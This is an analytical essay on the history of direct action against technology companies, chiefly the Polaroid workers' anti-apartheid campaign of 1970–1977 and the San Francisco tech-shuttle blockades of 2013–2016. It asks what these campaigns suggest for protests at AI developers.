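# Direct action against technology companies before AI safety activism: what it achieved and what it suggests for protests at AI developers

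## What direct action is and how to judge whether it worked

Direct action is protest that itself obstructs or withdraws something its target needs. People blockade a gate, occupy an office, go on strike or refuse to do particular work, and the target loses something whether or not its leaders listen. The term comes from the labor movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where anarchists and revolutionary trade unionists used it for what workers could do without waiting for an election. Technology companies have faced such campaigns since at least 1970, when employees of the camera maker Polaroid objected to the use of its products in the passbooks that South Africa's apartheid government made Black people carry. Later campaigns were about rents, military and police contracts, surveillance and data centers, and several were still running in 2026.

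Protest at AI companies over the risks of advanced AI is much younger. It began in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023) describes two people from the group Pause AI with a banner outside Google DeepMind's London offices. By July 2026, *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports, hundreds were marching between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of these protesters want companies to stop developing more capable systems, at least until somebody can show that they are safe or, as at the October 2026 rallies described in KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), until Congress has set rules. Stop AI, a group formed in 2024, wants an outright ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match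 people across most kinds of work. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts Stop AI, which openly prefers civil disobedience, with the people worried about these risks who have traditionally worked from the inside, with laboratories and think tanks. Stop AI argues that history shows nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly if enough people cooperate. The older campaigns against technology companies are a fair test of that claim.

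Petitions, lobbying and lawsuits differ from direct action because they leave the decision to someone else. Petitioners and lobbyists try to persuade a decision-maker who can usually refuse with little consequence. A lawsuit can stop a project, but a judge makes that decision. Boycotts are harder to classify, since customers who stop buying do withdraw something a company needs. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent struggle in 1973, classed boycotts and strikes as "noncooperation", separate from protest and persuasion, such as marches and group lobbying, and from "intervention", such as sit-ins and obstruction. *Browse Methods* (Lakey, 2011), which uses Sharp's catalogue to organize a database of campaigns, notes that noncooperation and intervention can both be coercive and warns against treating the classes as rigid.

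Consumer boycotts are still worth treating separately. Thirty people in front of a gate can stop something that same morning, whereas a boycott works only when a great many strangers join it. The public also can't easily boycott a product whose only buyer is a government agency, as in many fights over technology contracts.

An action can look like a blockade without disrupting a company's work. In February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of them until police removed some of the group. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist groups criminal trial*, this happened on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. OpenAI therefore probably lost little or no work. A hunger strike, like those that The San Francisco Standard (2025) covered outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, doesn't deprive a company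 of anything it needs to operate. It may put pressure on the company in a different way, by shaming the people inside or attracting reporters.

Real campaigns combine direct action with other tactics. In 1960 Black students across the US South occupied segregated lunch counters, and these sit-ins are one of the clearest examples of direct action. But *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) describes picket lines, mass meetings and economic boycotts around them, and in most cities established community leaders, rather than the students, negotiated with white businessmen. Asking whether direct action won such a campaign is therefore a simplification.

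### Why a company gives in, waits or punishes

*The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (Luders, 2010) explains why the targets of a movement give in to its demands by comparing two potential losses. The disruption cost is what a target loses if the protest continues, and the concession cost is what it loses by granting the demands. A target that weighs the two should give in when the disruption cost is larger. Much other writing about protest instead explains success by the protesters' numbers, their tactics and whether they stayed nonviolent.

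Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company has a police contract that will bring in another $3 million of profit. Protesters who want the company to drop the contract blockade its only office, which costs it $250,000 a week in lost work and extra security. If the managers expect the blockade to last more than 12 more weeks, dropping the contract is cheaper, because the remaining weeks would cost more than $3 million. If they expect it to end sooner, they will keep the contract. Money already lost doesn't affect the choice, since no decision will bring it back.

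So a target that waits is counting on the protesters to give up, and targets often try this first. Biggs and Andrews report that many white business and political leaders in 1960 expected the sit-ins to "fizzle". By May a store manager admitted that no end was in sight, and that month Nashville's lunch counters became the first to desegregate in response to the campaign.

Managers have other choices too. Here is the same company, still expecting 20 more weeks of blockade if it does nothing:

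| Course | What follows | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 more weeks of blockade | $5.0 million |
| Drop the contract | The blockade ends | $3.0 million |
| Announce a review, for $100,000 | Moderates go home; 10 more weeks | $2.6 million |
| Sue and dismiss protesters, for $500,000 | It works; 2 more weeks | $1.0 million |
| Sue and dismiss protesters, for $500,000 | It backfires; 40 more weeks | $10.5 million |

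Punishment costs the least of the options if it works and by far the most if it causes a backlash. On these figures, managers who think the chance of a backlash is above roughly one in five would do better to drop the contract than to punish. The review is attractive because it costs little and divides the opposition.

There are real examples of both moves. Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters* applies Luders's model to Northern Ireland in 1968, when a civil rights movement was pressing the Unionist government on housing, jobs and votes for the Catholic minority. In October, an Irish television crew filmed police baton-charging marchers in Derry. The footage was shown abroad, and pressure from London on the Unionist government grew. In November the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, offered a Five-Point Plan that promised fairer housing allocation but not universal suffrage in local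 elections. Moderate groups called a truce, while student radicals planned another march.

Luders calls a target that behaves like this a "vacillator". The model predicts that a target will swing between token concessions, negotiation and repression when its disruption cost and concession cost are both high. A target with a high disruption cost and a low concession cost should accommodate the movement, and one with a low disruption cost and a high concession cost should resist it. If both costs are low, the target should follow local custom.

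Concession cost usually includes more than the thing demanded, because yielding may encourage the next group of protesters or anger somebody else. In *Local Struggles*, Luders (2012) therefore describes targets as weighing what third parties are likely to do as well as their own exposure. Third parties can keep a target from conceding even when it is willing. In Austin, Texas, the managers of two national chains, Woolworth's and Kress, would not desegregate their lunch counters unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". In Albany, Georgia, the city commission blocked businesses that were trying to concede.

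One weakness of the model is that it assumes decision-makers weigh costs. Turner and De Fazio think it leaves out ideology and emotion, and they cite William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister. Craig faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted, so under the model he should have vacillated. Instead he opposed the movement throughout, lost his job over it and went on to lead a hardline party. A company executive could act the same way. Fishman and Everson object that movements can also win without disruption, through what the two call conversation with those in power. A company whose managers come to agree with the protesters will concede even if disruption costs it almost nothing.

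### Four questions for every campaign

Strikes, blockades and zoning fights are hard to compare by how dramatic they were. Four questions put them on one footing:

1. What did the protesters demand?
2. What did the company or public body concede?
3. Did the concession last?
4. Did substitution undo it?

Success should be judged against the demand people made at the time, because campaigners tend to remember having asked for what they got. If there were several demands, each should be judged separately. Northern Ireland's government, for example, gave way on housing, where it had less to lose than on votes.

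A concession is a change by a company or public body that meets all or part of what protesters demanded. Much of what companies announce under pressure does not qualify. A review, a set of principles or a meeting with the chief executive may lead to a concession, but of these, only a meeting that protesters asked for is itself a concession. A change that meets only part of what protesters demanded counts as a partial concession, and a promise counts only as a promise until someone carries it out.

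Durability matters especially with technology companies because they often respond to criticism with a moratorium, which can lapse once attention moves elsewhere. A company may also cancel a contract and later resume the work through a subcontractor. Any judgment about an ongoing campaign therefore holds only as of the date it is made.

Substitution means that another company, site or product takes the place of the one that protesters stopped. As an example, Biggs and Andrews cite a study of violence at US abortion clinics. Abortion rates fell briefly in the area around the clinic and rose in nearby areas. How much substitution matters depends on what the protesters wanted. If a company builds an office across town instead, neighbors who wanted it kept off their street have still won, but people who objected to the work done inside it have won very little.

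### The problem of cause

A campaign can score well on all four questions without having caused any change. Companies seldom admit to yielding, because an admission would show the next group of protesters that blockades work. Campaigners have an incentive to claim victories, which bring in recruits and donations. A company under blockade may also be facing a hostile legislature, bad publicity or a contract that was losing money anyway. The skeptics whom Biggs and Andrews discuss doubt that protest has much effect at all, arguing that it imposes only trivial costs and that public opinion and political parties account for most of the change.

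The timing of a concession is the easiest evidence to get, but it is also very easy to misread. A company that refuses for years and then gives way in the third week of a strike has probably responded to the strike. But protesters also gather when a decision is already near, so some concessions would have come that month anyway. Companies can also obscure the timing. Six Nashville stores, for example, desegregated their lunch counters simultaneously, on a trial basis and with no advance press coverage.

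What decision-makers said is better evidence, provided one considers what they stood to gain by saying it. An admission that embarrasses the speaker is much stronger evidence than a public denial from a company's press office, which is worth almost nothing. *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, an essay by the historian Kevin Young, argues that the civil rights movement won because it directly hurt white business owners, and it includes a good example of such an admission. In Birmingham, Alabama, the real estate magnate Sidney Smyer led the business elite's push for integration in 1963 amid a boycott and related disruption. "I'm still a segregationist," he said that May, as quoted in ArcaMax's reprint of the essay, which is strong evidence that he was not acting out of a change of heart.

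Private records can be better still. Turner and De Fazio had the minutes of a meeting at Downing Street on 4 November 1968, less than three weeks before the Five-Point Plan. A British minister, Alice Bacon, credits television coverage of the Derry riot in those minutes with creating strong feeling in Britain for "one man – one vote". Such documents usually become public late. Companies have no duty to open their archives, so their records often come out only through a leak or a lawsuit.

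The remaining approach is to look at comparable places where nobody protested. Biggs and Andrews did this for 334 Southern cities, some of which desegregated their lunch counters without a local sit-in. A history of successful protests would leave those cities out. Simply comparing cities with and without sit-ins would also mislead, because students were more likely to protest where the movement was already strong and the politics favorable, and those conditions might have brought desegregation by themselves. After allowing for such differences, Biggs and Andrews still found that a sit-in greatly raised the probability of desegregation, as did protest in nearby cities. This means that some cities without sit-ins may have desegregated because their leaders had seen protests nearby. Counting those cities as untouched by protest makes protest look less effective than it was.

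It also helps to start with places where people could have protested, whether or not they did. In *Movement Emergence and Success*, McAdam describes a study with Hilary Boudet of 20 communities proposed as sites for major energy projects, and cautions that sustained movements are exceedingly rare. Anyone who studies only famous fights will miss the towns where residents didn't protest, and won't learn how many projects in those towns failed for other reasons.

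Technology campaigns seldom offer as many as 334 comparable cases. Data centers come closest, because developers propose similar buildings in many towns and only some of the towns resist. A single cloud contract at one company has no obvious comparison, so evidence that a protest caused a decision has to come from the timing of events and whatever the decision-makers reveal.

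## Polaroid workers against South Africa's passbook photographs, 1970–1977

In September 1970 Caroline Hunter, a young chemist at Polaroid in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a company photographer, were going to lunch when they noticed a mock-up of an identity card for a South African mines department on a bulletin board. Hunter recalled, in a quotation published by Boston Art Review, that the card showed the face of one of Williams's colleagues but had an African name. Neither of them had known that Polaroid did business in South Africa. According to Ramirez's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa*, they spent two weeks researching in the library after work, and on 1 October Williams told an executive what they had learned. Managers first said they didn't know whether Polaroid was in South Africa, then said any presence was small,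 and asked Williams to find out more. He skipped the next meeting. Within days he and Hunter had formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and were posting flyers around the company, including one that read "Polaroid imprisons Black people in just 60 seconds."

### What the passbooks did

The South African government used passbooks to enforce much of apartheid, its system of legal racial separation. Thompson explains in *The Labour of Solidarity* that Black South Africans over 16 had to carry a book containing their photograph, fingerprints, address and employer's name. Without the employer's signature, they could not stay longer than 72 hours in a "white" area, which meant most of the country. Thompson cites a 1971 New York Times report that about 44,000 people, half of all prisoners in South Africa, were in jail for pass offenses. According to Ramirez, officials also used the rules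 to steer labor, tightening them to keep workers on farms and in mines and loosening them when city factories ran short of workers.

The photograph tied each passbook to one person and let police on the street check the holder's face, since they couldn't check fingerprints there. *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019) shows that the government still had trouble making the system work. Officials had to register people scattered across a large country, the lamination on the books came loose, and many people forged their books or reported them lost. Polaroid's ID-2 system, which went on sale in 1966, seemed to solve these problems. It combined a portrait and the holder's details in a single photograph, sealed it in plastic and could serve up to 200 people an hour.

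It is doubtful whether the government ever made passbooks with the ID-2. In *Polaroid Fires Workers*, an article in the radical magazine Science for the People, Rubenzahl (1971) asserted that the system was producing all 15 million of them. Jelonnek found no proof of large-scale use and could not locate any passbook in the ID-2's format. Polaroid had sold 65 ID-2 systems to its South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch. Employees who defended the company in 1971 said 52 of these went to private firms and 13 to the military.

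The evidence about film is much better. The same employees said 10 percent of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, while the protesters said the company had admitted to about 20 percent. Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013), whose writer also wrote a book on Polaroid, disputes parts of the usual story but agrees that the government used the company's film for its identity photographs.

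### Three demands and a boycott

On 8 October 1970 more than 200 people, mostly Polaroid employees, rallied near the company's headquarters, according to a Harvard Crimson report, *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). The demands presented that day, listed in a statement by the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970), were that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, announce its position on apartheid in both the United States and South Africa, and give its South African profits to African liberation movements.

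Managers had tried to pre-empt the rally. In a memo dated 6 October, they told employees there was "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government was using the ID-2 for apartheid. They acknowledged that some passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, which anyone could buy, but said that other manufacturers supplied the government's cameras. On 21 October, according to a second memo quoted in *Actions at Polaroid* (Contreas, 1971), the company stopped selling, directly or indirectly, any product that might be used for passbooks, including film. It did not leave South Africa, however, and on 27 October the movement called for a worldwide boycott.

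This was an early contract campaign, one that tries to make a company drop a particular customer, although the workers wanted Polaroid to stop doing business in South Africa altogether. It involved little direct action in the strict sense, as nobody appears to have stopped making film or refused an assignment. Polaroid had no union, and the group was small. Time's *Polaroid's Big Gamble on Small Cameras* reports that it started with a dozen employees. They relied on rallies, flyers and the boycott, and on embarrassing a company that was proud of its liberal reputation.

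### The "experiment" and the dismissals

Polaroid replied publicly on 25 November with a newspaper advertisement. The company wrote "We abhor apartheid" but answered "We don't know" to the question of whether it should leave South Africa. A committee of Black and white employees would study the question and send four members to South Africa, on a trip the protesters were not invited to join. Time reports that Edwin Land, Polaroid's founder and president, promised to carry out whatever the group decided.

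The inquiry was seriously flawed because South Africans who called for economic withdrawal were committing a crime that could carry the death penalty, as Margaret Marshall, a former president of the country's national student union, pointed out in the Boston Globe. Some people spoke to the visitors anyway. Before flying home, Chuck Jones, one of the two Black members of the team, told a Johannesburg newspaper that the team could recommend an immediate end to supplies because the products were "promoting the cause of apartheid". But he also passed on the view of a man in Soweto that if Polaroid left, the government would find another dealer with a slower camera, and people would spend longer being humiliated.

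In full-page advertisements in mid-January 1971, Polaroid announced that it would stay in South Africa for an experimental year and then review the results. Frank & Hirsch would stop selling to the government, raise its Black employees' pay and train them for important jobs. Polaroid would also pay for Black education, including the expenses of about 500 students. The Financial Mail, a South African business weekly, thought the education plan promising but had doubts about the jobs. Black supervisors at Frank & Hirsch had no authority over white workers, and the government had said it would not let Black people supervise whites.

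Hunter saw the study and the experiment as ways to delay. She told Democracy Now!'s *Polaroid & Apartheid* (2013) that going to interview people who were "imprisoned by your system was just disingenuous". She and Williams took the campaign to a United Nations committee in February. The day before they testified, they and other workers climbed onto the stage with banners at a scientific conference where Land was about to speak.

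On 9 February Polaroid's managers warned all employees that publicly supporting a boycott was misconduct and could get them fired. The next day they suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, who worked in sales, and on 24 February they fired both, as Rubenzahl recounts. Hunter and Walton had no union, so they could appeal only to Polaroid's own officers. Williams had already left the company. Thompson writes that Polaroid fired him in 1970, while Jelonnek cites a journalist's account that he was forced to resign. Google and Microsoft also later dismissed workers who protested over contracts.

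More than 100 people picketed headquarters the following day. Supporters also asked the Harvard Cooperative Society, which ran campus stores, to stop selling Polaroid products. Its directors refused, saying Polaroid was taking positive steps to end apartheid. The experiment had given them a respectable reason not to join the boycott.

This mixture of reform and punishment quieted the protest inside Polaroid. Jelonnek finds that the movement's activity gradually died down after the dismissals. Its leaders had also made some claims that were easy to reject. Jelonnek thinks Williams probably damaged the group's credibility by warning a congressional hearing in 1971 that the ID-2 would bring Americans "their first days of slavery". Hunter, however, told Democracy Now! that losing her job gave her more time to campaign. She and her allies lobbied the city councils of Cambridge and Boston, and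 met Congressman Ron Dellums, whose sanctions legislation eventually passed over a presidential veto.

### The withdrawal of 1977

Thomas Wyman, a senior vice president of Polaroid, acknowledged at the same 1971 hearing that South African officials might still obtain film indirectly despite the ban on government sales. They did obtain it, from Polaroid's own distributor, Frank & Hirsch, which billed the sales through a Johannesburg drugstore and delivered the goods in unmarked cartons.

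In 1975 a former employee of the distributor arranged for a copy of a delivery note to reach the United States. It listed Polaroid film for the government bureau that administered the passbooks. An American anti-apartheid group eventually passed the information to Robert Lenzner, a Boston Globe reporter. Investigators sent by Polaroid confirmed the sales, which the company's management denied having known about. On 21 November 1977 Polaroid decided to cut its business ties with South Africa. GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*, an archive record of a Boston television program, credits Lenzner's article with spurring the decision and describes Polaroid as the first major American firm to leave for political reasons.

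### What the workers won

The workers' main demand was that Polaroid leave South Africa, which it did seven years later. Within weeks of the demand, the company condemned apartheid, at least in American newspapers, prompting South Africa's ambassador to complain of a "holier than thou" approach. Polaroid did not agree to give its profits to liberation movements, but they received some of its money because Boston's Black United Front, a community group, voted to give them half of the $20,000 the company had donated to it.

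Polaroid's early concession, a ban on sales to the South African government, formally stood from 1971 to 1977, but the delivery note shows that its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, was breaking it by September 1975 at the latest. The workers had objected from the beginning that Polaroid could not control its distributor, and they were right. Polaroid's withdrawal from South Africa seems to have been more durable. Neither Jelonnek nor Thompson mentions a return, although in the first weeks after withdrawing Polaroid had not told its distributors in other countries to stop selling there.

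South Africa's government hardly needed to replace Polaroid. Even by the protesters' figure, about 80 percent of passbook photographs were already on other companies' film, and Polaroid said the cameras came from its competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Leave S. Africa, Stop Selling Products There* reported that Eastman Kodak, the world's largest photographic company, kept selling in the country until 1986. Film was therefore still available, though this doesn't prove that Kodak supplied the passbook offices. The government didn't abolish passbooks until 1986, nine years after Polaroid left, so the withdrawal probably changed very little for the people who had to carry them.

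The workers' campaign mattered more as a precedent, which was part of their aim, since they thought every American company in South Africa propped up apartheid. Its effect was mixed at first. *The World Is Watching*, a 2006 business history, argues that Polaroid's experiment led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student divestment movements at Harvard and elsewhere. It also traces the Sullivan Principles to the experiment. American companies that signed this 1977 code promised to treat their South African workers as they would treat workers at home, but they could stay in the country. According to the book, a larger movement for complete withdrawal began only after this kind of engagement had proved futile.

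### How much the workers caused

The workers almost certainly caused the concessions of 1970. According to their pamphlet, managers had twice considered the South African business, about six and two years earlier, and kept it both times. Managers then restricted film sales 13 days after a rally. Jelonnek notes that Polaroid presented the ID-2 as the leading industrial use of instant photography in every annual report from 1966 to 1969, but stopped mentioning it in the reports from 1970 onward.

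Bad publicity probably did more than lost sales to make Polaroid respond. Thompson cites a person familiar with the company's response, who recalled that South African profits were only about $300,000 a year but that Hunter and Williams had generated enough negative press to force a reply. Polaroid put South Africa at less than half of one percent of its worldwide business, and the Financial Mail estimated the company's annual profit there at 150,000 to 200,000 rand, or $210,000 to $280,000 at the time. Rubenzahl puts the cost of one day of advertisements for the experiment at $100,000, which would be more than a third of that profit.

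Polaroid held out for seven years even though leaving would have cost it so little. Land said at the time that if the company cut off its South African business at once, it would face "a series of new demands", and that other companies were watching. Luders would count that fear as part of the concession cost. Managers may resist dropping a customer worth almost nothing to the company if they think the next demand will be about something they value.

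The workers' part in the 1977 withdrawal is harder to establish. The archive of Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement describes the withdrawal as following a long campaign by Polaroid's largely Black American workforce, but the organized protest inside the company had faded years before. The immediate cause was a leaked document that a reporter had obtained. The experiment also became very difficult to defend after the activist Steve Biko died in police custody that September and the South African government banned many Black organizations in October, including the education group that Polaroid had been funding.

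But the leak was damaging because Polaroid, under pressure from its workers, had publicly promised to stop selling to the government. Hundreds of American companies were still doing business in South Africa in 1977. Without the 1970 campaign, the delivery note would have recorded a routine sale of film, a newspaper probably wouldn't have made much of it, and Polaroid probably wouldn't have left that year.

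## The San Francisco tech-shuttle blockades, 2013–2016

In December 2013, protesters in San Francisco stood in front of the private buses that carried technology workers to Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley companies, a more physical tactic than the flyers, rallies and boycott that Polaroid's workers had relied on. They wanted the city to stop evictions and make the industry pay for housing. The city later introduced a permit system for the buses, but officials had begun drafting it months before the first blockade.

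### Private buses at public stops

Google's shuttle service in San Francisco began in 2004 with two stops and 155 passengers a day. By 2014 the company was running about 57 buses there, according to the city budget analyst's *Memo to Supervisor Mar* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2014). Yahoo, Genentech, Apple and Facebook had started their own services.

Any vehicle could load passengers at a white curb, but state law reserved red curbs for public transit, and stopping there illegally carried a $271 fine (Metro Magazine, *San Francisco proposal allows Muni, private carriers to share stops*). Shuttle drivers used the red curbs anyway. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's public transit system, Muni, seldom ticketed them unless a shuttle caused a problem, such as blocking a Muni bus.

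Tenants' groups chose the buses partly because nobody paid attention to their other protests. In *Mediating the Tech Boom*, McElroy (2017) describes a press conference that activists held in September 2013 outside the home of a 97-year-old woman whose new landlord was evicting her, to which no reporters came. Three months later, many of the same people, including McElroy, blocked a bus, and journalists were soon booking flights from as far away as France and Japan.

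Protesters could also find a bus more easily than a landlord. The 97-year-old's building belonged to a shell company named after the building's address, with an investment firm behind it, while the Google bus came to the same corner every working day. The unenforced fine made the grievance easy to explain, since an ordinary driver who stopped at a red curb could expect a ticket.

### The blockades

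On 9 December 2013, about 30 people in yellow safety vests, by Mission Local's count, surrounded a Google bus at 24th and Valencia streets in the Mission District. They posed as officers of an invented city agency and wrote the bus a ticket. They held it for more than half an hour, according to the Benton Institute's *Protesters block Google bus in San Francisco Mission*. A labor activist from Oakland pretended to be an angry Google employee and told them to find somewhere they could afford to live.

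Heart of the City, the collective that organized the action, called on the city to declare a state of emergency, stop all no-fault evictions and keep technology companies' buses out of residential neighborhoods, according to its website as quoted in eWeek's *Google Employee Bus Protested in San Francisco*. In a no-fault eviction, the tenant has done nothing wrong; the landlord may, for example, be taking the building off the rental market. The collective also wanted the industry to pay for its impact on the city. The organizer Leslie Dreyer writes in *Google Bus Blockades for a Right to the City* that the money was to go to affordable housing, eviction defense, public transit and measures against property speculation.

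On 20 December protesters stopped an Apple bus at the same corner. Heart of the City's *Apple Bus Block* (2013) lists their demands, starting with a moratorium on no-fault evictions, and says they opposed displacement rather than technology. When police arrived, the protesters followed orders to move to the sidewalk, and the bus left at 9:20.

In Oakland that morning, one group stopped a Google bus at a train station without damaging it. Near another station, people unfurled a banner telling Google to "F*** off" and somebody smashed a bus's rear window. KQED's *Anti-Eviction Protesters in S.F., Oakland Again Target Silicon Valley Buses* contrasts the Oakland protests with those in San Francisco, which had been nonviolent and more focused on evictions. The Bay Area Council, a business group representing the shuttle operators, condemned the "vandalism and violence". KQED's *Aboard the Google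 Bus, Looking Out at the Protest* reports a passenger's tweet that he drove an hour to Oakland to catch the bus because he couldn't afford to live closer to work.

The tactic also spread to Seattle and San Jose, and became more theatrical. On 1 April 2014, activists in San Francisco launched "Gmuni", a fake Google program that offered the public free rides on Google's shuttles. They handed out passes, and acrobats in Google's colors blocked a shuttle while people tried to board.

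The blockades disrupted little work at the companies. A typical one held up one or two buses for about half an hour. SFMTA's *Commuter Shuttle Pilot Program Evaluation Report* (2015) found an average of 29 riders on large coaches leaving the city, so a blockade delayed perhaps 30 to 60 of the 8,500 people who rode permitted shuttles on a weekday. Those riders could work during the delay because the coaches had wireless internet. The direct disruption cost, in Luders's terms, was close to zero, so any real pressure on the companies had to come from publicity.

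### Was it really a billion dollars?

The mock ticket charged Google and the other companies $1 billion for two years of illegal stops. Dreyer says the activists started from the transit agency's own estimate of about 7,100 stops a day. At $271 a stop, that comes to $1.92 million a day, or almost exactly $1 billion over the 520 weekdays in two years. The number of stops is doubtful, however. The Bay Area Council put it at 4,000 a day, and the transit agency later estimated 2,302 a day for June 2014.

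| Stops per weekday | Whose figure | Fines over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7,100 | Protesters | $1.0 billion |
| 4,000 | Bay Area Council | $564 million |
| 2,302 | SFMTA | $324 million |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because it covers only the 101 loading zones the agency was about to approve, and shuttle operators had asked for more than 240. The highest figure is also flawed, because it treats every stop as illegal, although some were at white curbs, and applies one daily count to two years in which the service was growing.

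The city could never have collected anything like these sums, because companies would surely have moved their buses to legal curbs first. An average of 5.7 people got on or off at each stop, so a $271 fine for every stop would have come to about $95 a day for each commuter. The transit agency believed that operators would have accepted even a significant increase in tickets as a cost of doing business, but it was issuing very few. Consistent enforcement would have seriously threatened the shuttles as they then operated, and the city gave up that option by making the stops legal.

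### A dollar a stop

The transit agency's board approved an 18-month pilot program on 21 January 2014. Protesters blocked two buses for about 30 minutes that morning and later joined two hours of public comment, but the vote was unanimous. KQED's *Yet Another Protest Against Tech Buses as San Francisco Adopts Shuttle Plan* reports that companies with permits could share about 200 stops, many of them Muni's, for $1 each time a bus stopped. The protesters replied that "$1 doesn't stop displacement" in a press release that day.

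The blockades may have made officials hurry, but they did not produce the program, even though this step came six weeks after the first one. The SFMTA had presented its *Private Commuter Shuttles Policy Draft Proposal* (2013) in July, five months before anyone blocked a bus. Metro Magazine reports that businesses and universities had received the plan well, apart from worries about the fee and about losing the freedom to move their stops. In December, Google told the Los Angeles Times that it was already working with the city on a shuttle policy (*Protesters block Google and Apple buses, vandalize one*, 2013).

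Opponents then tried to stop the pilot through environmental law. California requires public agencies to study projects that could significantly affect the environment, but the city had exempted the pilot from review. A coalition of labor, tenant and environmental groups appealed, arguing that pushing people out of their homes counted as an environmental effect. Supervisor David Campos called the city's reasoning circular because it treated the shuttles' illegal stops as existing conditions and then concluded that permitting them would change little. The Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's legislature, rejected the appeal 8–2 on the evening of the Gmuni protest. *Supervisors defy progessive community, approve Google Bus Project* (Redmond, 2014) gives the fullest account of the hearing but is very partisan. Redmond was freelancing for a union that had joined the appeal.

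The fee rose from $1 to $3.55 before the program started that August. SFBay (2014) reports that shuttle companies had requested about 40 percent fewer stops than the agency expected, and that the agency planned more enforcement. Spreading the same budget over 40 percent fewer stops would have raised the fee only to about $1.67, so most of the increase must have come from higher planned spending. Anger about illegal stops may have encouraged the agency to spend more on enforcement, but the fee still covered only the cost of regulating the shuttles.

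Metro Magazine explains that under Proposition 218, the agency could not charge more than the cost of providing the service. The blockades therefore could not have turned the bus-stop fee into a housing fund. The budget analyst suggested a special tax on shuttle providers to pay for things like affordable housing, but that would have required a public vote.

In its October 2015 evaluation of the pilot, the agency estimated that shuttle stops had risen 29 percent, from 2,302 to 2,978 a day. This exaggerates the growth in traffic, because before the pilot many shuttles were stopping at places the agency wasn't counting, and some of the increase came from drivers moving to approved zones. Shuttles blocked Muni buses 35 percent less often per stop than before. In a survey of 546 shuttle riders about what they would do without the shuttle, 47 percent said they would drive to work alone, 29 percent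 would take public transit, 14 percent would look for a job closer to home and 5 percent would move closer to work.

In November the board voted to keep the program after the pilot. *Controversial Google Buses Are About to Become Permanent in San Francisco* (Addady, 2015) quotes Supervisor Scott Wiener defending it: "Whether or not they have access to shuttles, they're going to live here."

### Did the shuttles raise rents?

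Wiener was answering the protesters' central claim, that buses to Silicon Valley let well-paid workers live in the Mission and outbid the people already there. Two studies that the budget analyst reviewed in 2014 had found higher rents and faster-rising property values near the stops. But neither controlled for other things that make a neighborhood attractive, so they couldn't show that the shuttles caused either.

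The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, which McElroy cofounded, calculated that 69 percent of no-fault evictions took place within four blocks of a shuttle stop. The figure means little without a comparison to the share of the city's rental homes that were also that close to a stop. That share may have been large, since the city is compact and had more than 200 stops.

Companies also put stops where their employees already lived. The transit agency added seven zones that no operator had requested, some because residents had asked for them, and by July 2015 no shuttles were using them. The 25 busiest zones were all at or within two blocks of places the operators had chosen. Some workers may still have moved to be near a stop, and McElroy says speculators sought out buildings close to stops. Stop locations and housing demand probably influenced each other.

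A better test is what riders would have done without the buses, but survey results differ widely. In a survey cited by the budget analyst, 40 percent of regional shuttle riders said they would move closer to work, compared with 5 percent of riders in the transit agency's survey. The agency's sample also included people who worked in San Francisco, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all 26 people who said they would move were regional commuters, they would make up only 6 percent of the regional commuters in the sample. A likelier explanation is that the agency sent out its survey through employers and shuttle operators during a fight over the program's future. Riders who wanted to keep their bus had a reason to say they would otherwise drive.

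Even the higher figure, 40 percent, would be only about 1,600 of the roughly 4,000 regional riders the analyst counted. At the April 2014 hearing, Wiener used a lower estimate of about 1,000 people and asked whether their leaving would matter in a city that had grown by 75,000. Richard Drury, the opponents' lawyer, replied that the effect was cumulative and highly localized.

Drury had a point about particular blocks. A thousand well-paid renters concentrated around a few stops could push up rents there, and the shuttles probably did. But removing them probably would not have prevented a large share of the city's evictions. The Bay Area Council blamed the region's failure to build enough housing over 30 years. Although the group was speaking for the shuttle operators, a shortage on that scale would have kept rents high with or without the buses.

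### The February 2016 deal

When the city replaced the pilot with a longer-term program, a local of the Service Employees International Union and the Coalition for Fair, Legal and Environmental Transit filed another environmental appeal. The appeal gave them a veto point, a decision at which an official or body can legally stop a project. Activists also kept blocking buses. 48 Hills' *As city debates deal, Google bus protests continue* (2016) reports that they stopped six a few hours before the supervisors debated the program.

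Three supervisors negotiated a settlement, and the opponents withdrew their appeal. Two of the three, London Breed and Norman Yee, had voted against the opponents in 2014. According to SFist, the deal was meant to avoid an appeal that might have interrupted the shuttles. The blockades kept the subject in the news, but the other side probably negotiated because of the appeal, which could have stopped every permitted bus for months rather than six buses for a morning.

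The opponents gained little. The city agreed not to exceed 125 shuttle stops, the number it already had, without an environmental review, and it did not limit the number of buses. The number of vehicles operators had registered rose from 479 in March 2015 to 789 by November 2016, according to KQED's *S.F.'s Google Bus Program Making Progress, Report Says*, while ridership had risen 15 percent since the pilot.

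The deal's other main promise was a study of replacing the scattered stops with a few central hubs. The county transportation authority's *Commuter Shuttle Hub Study* (SFCTA, 2016) modeled four versions, from a single hub to a network of 17 stops. It projected that ridership would fall by 24 to 45 percent and that nearly all the riders who left would drive. SFMTA's *Commuter Shuttle Mid-Program Evaluation and Hub Study Now Available* reports that this would add 1,780 to 3,300 cars a day. The hub study did not examine rents or displacement, which were the reasons opponents had objected to the shuttles.

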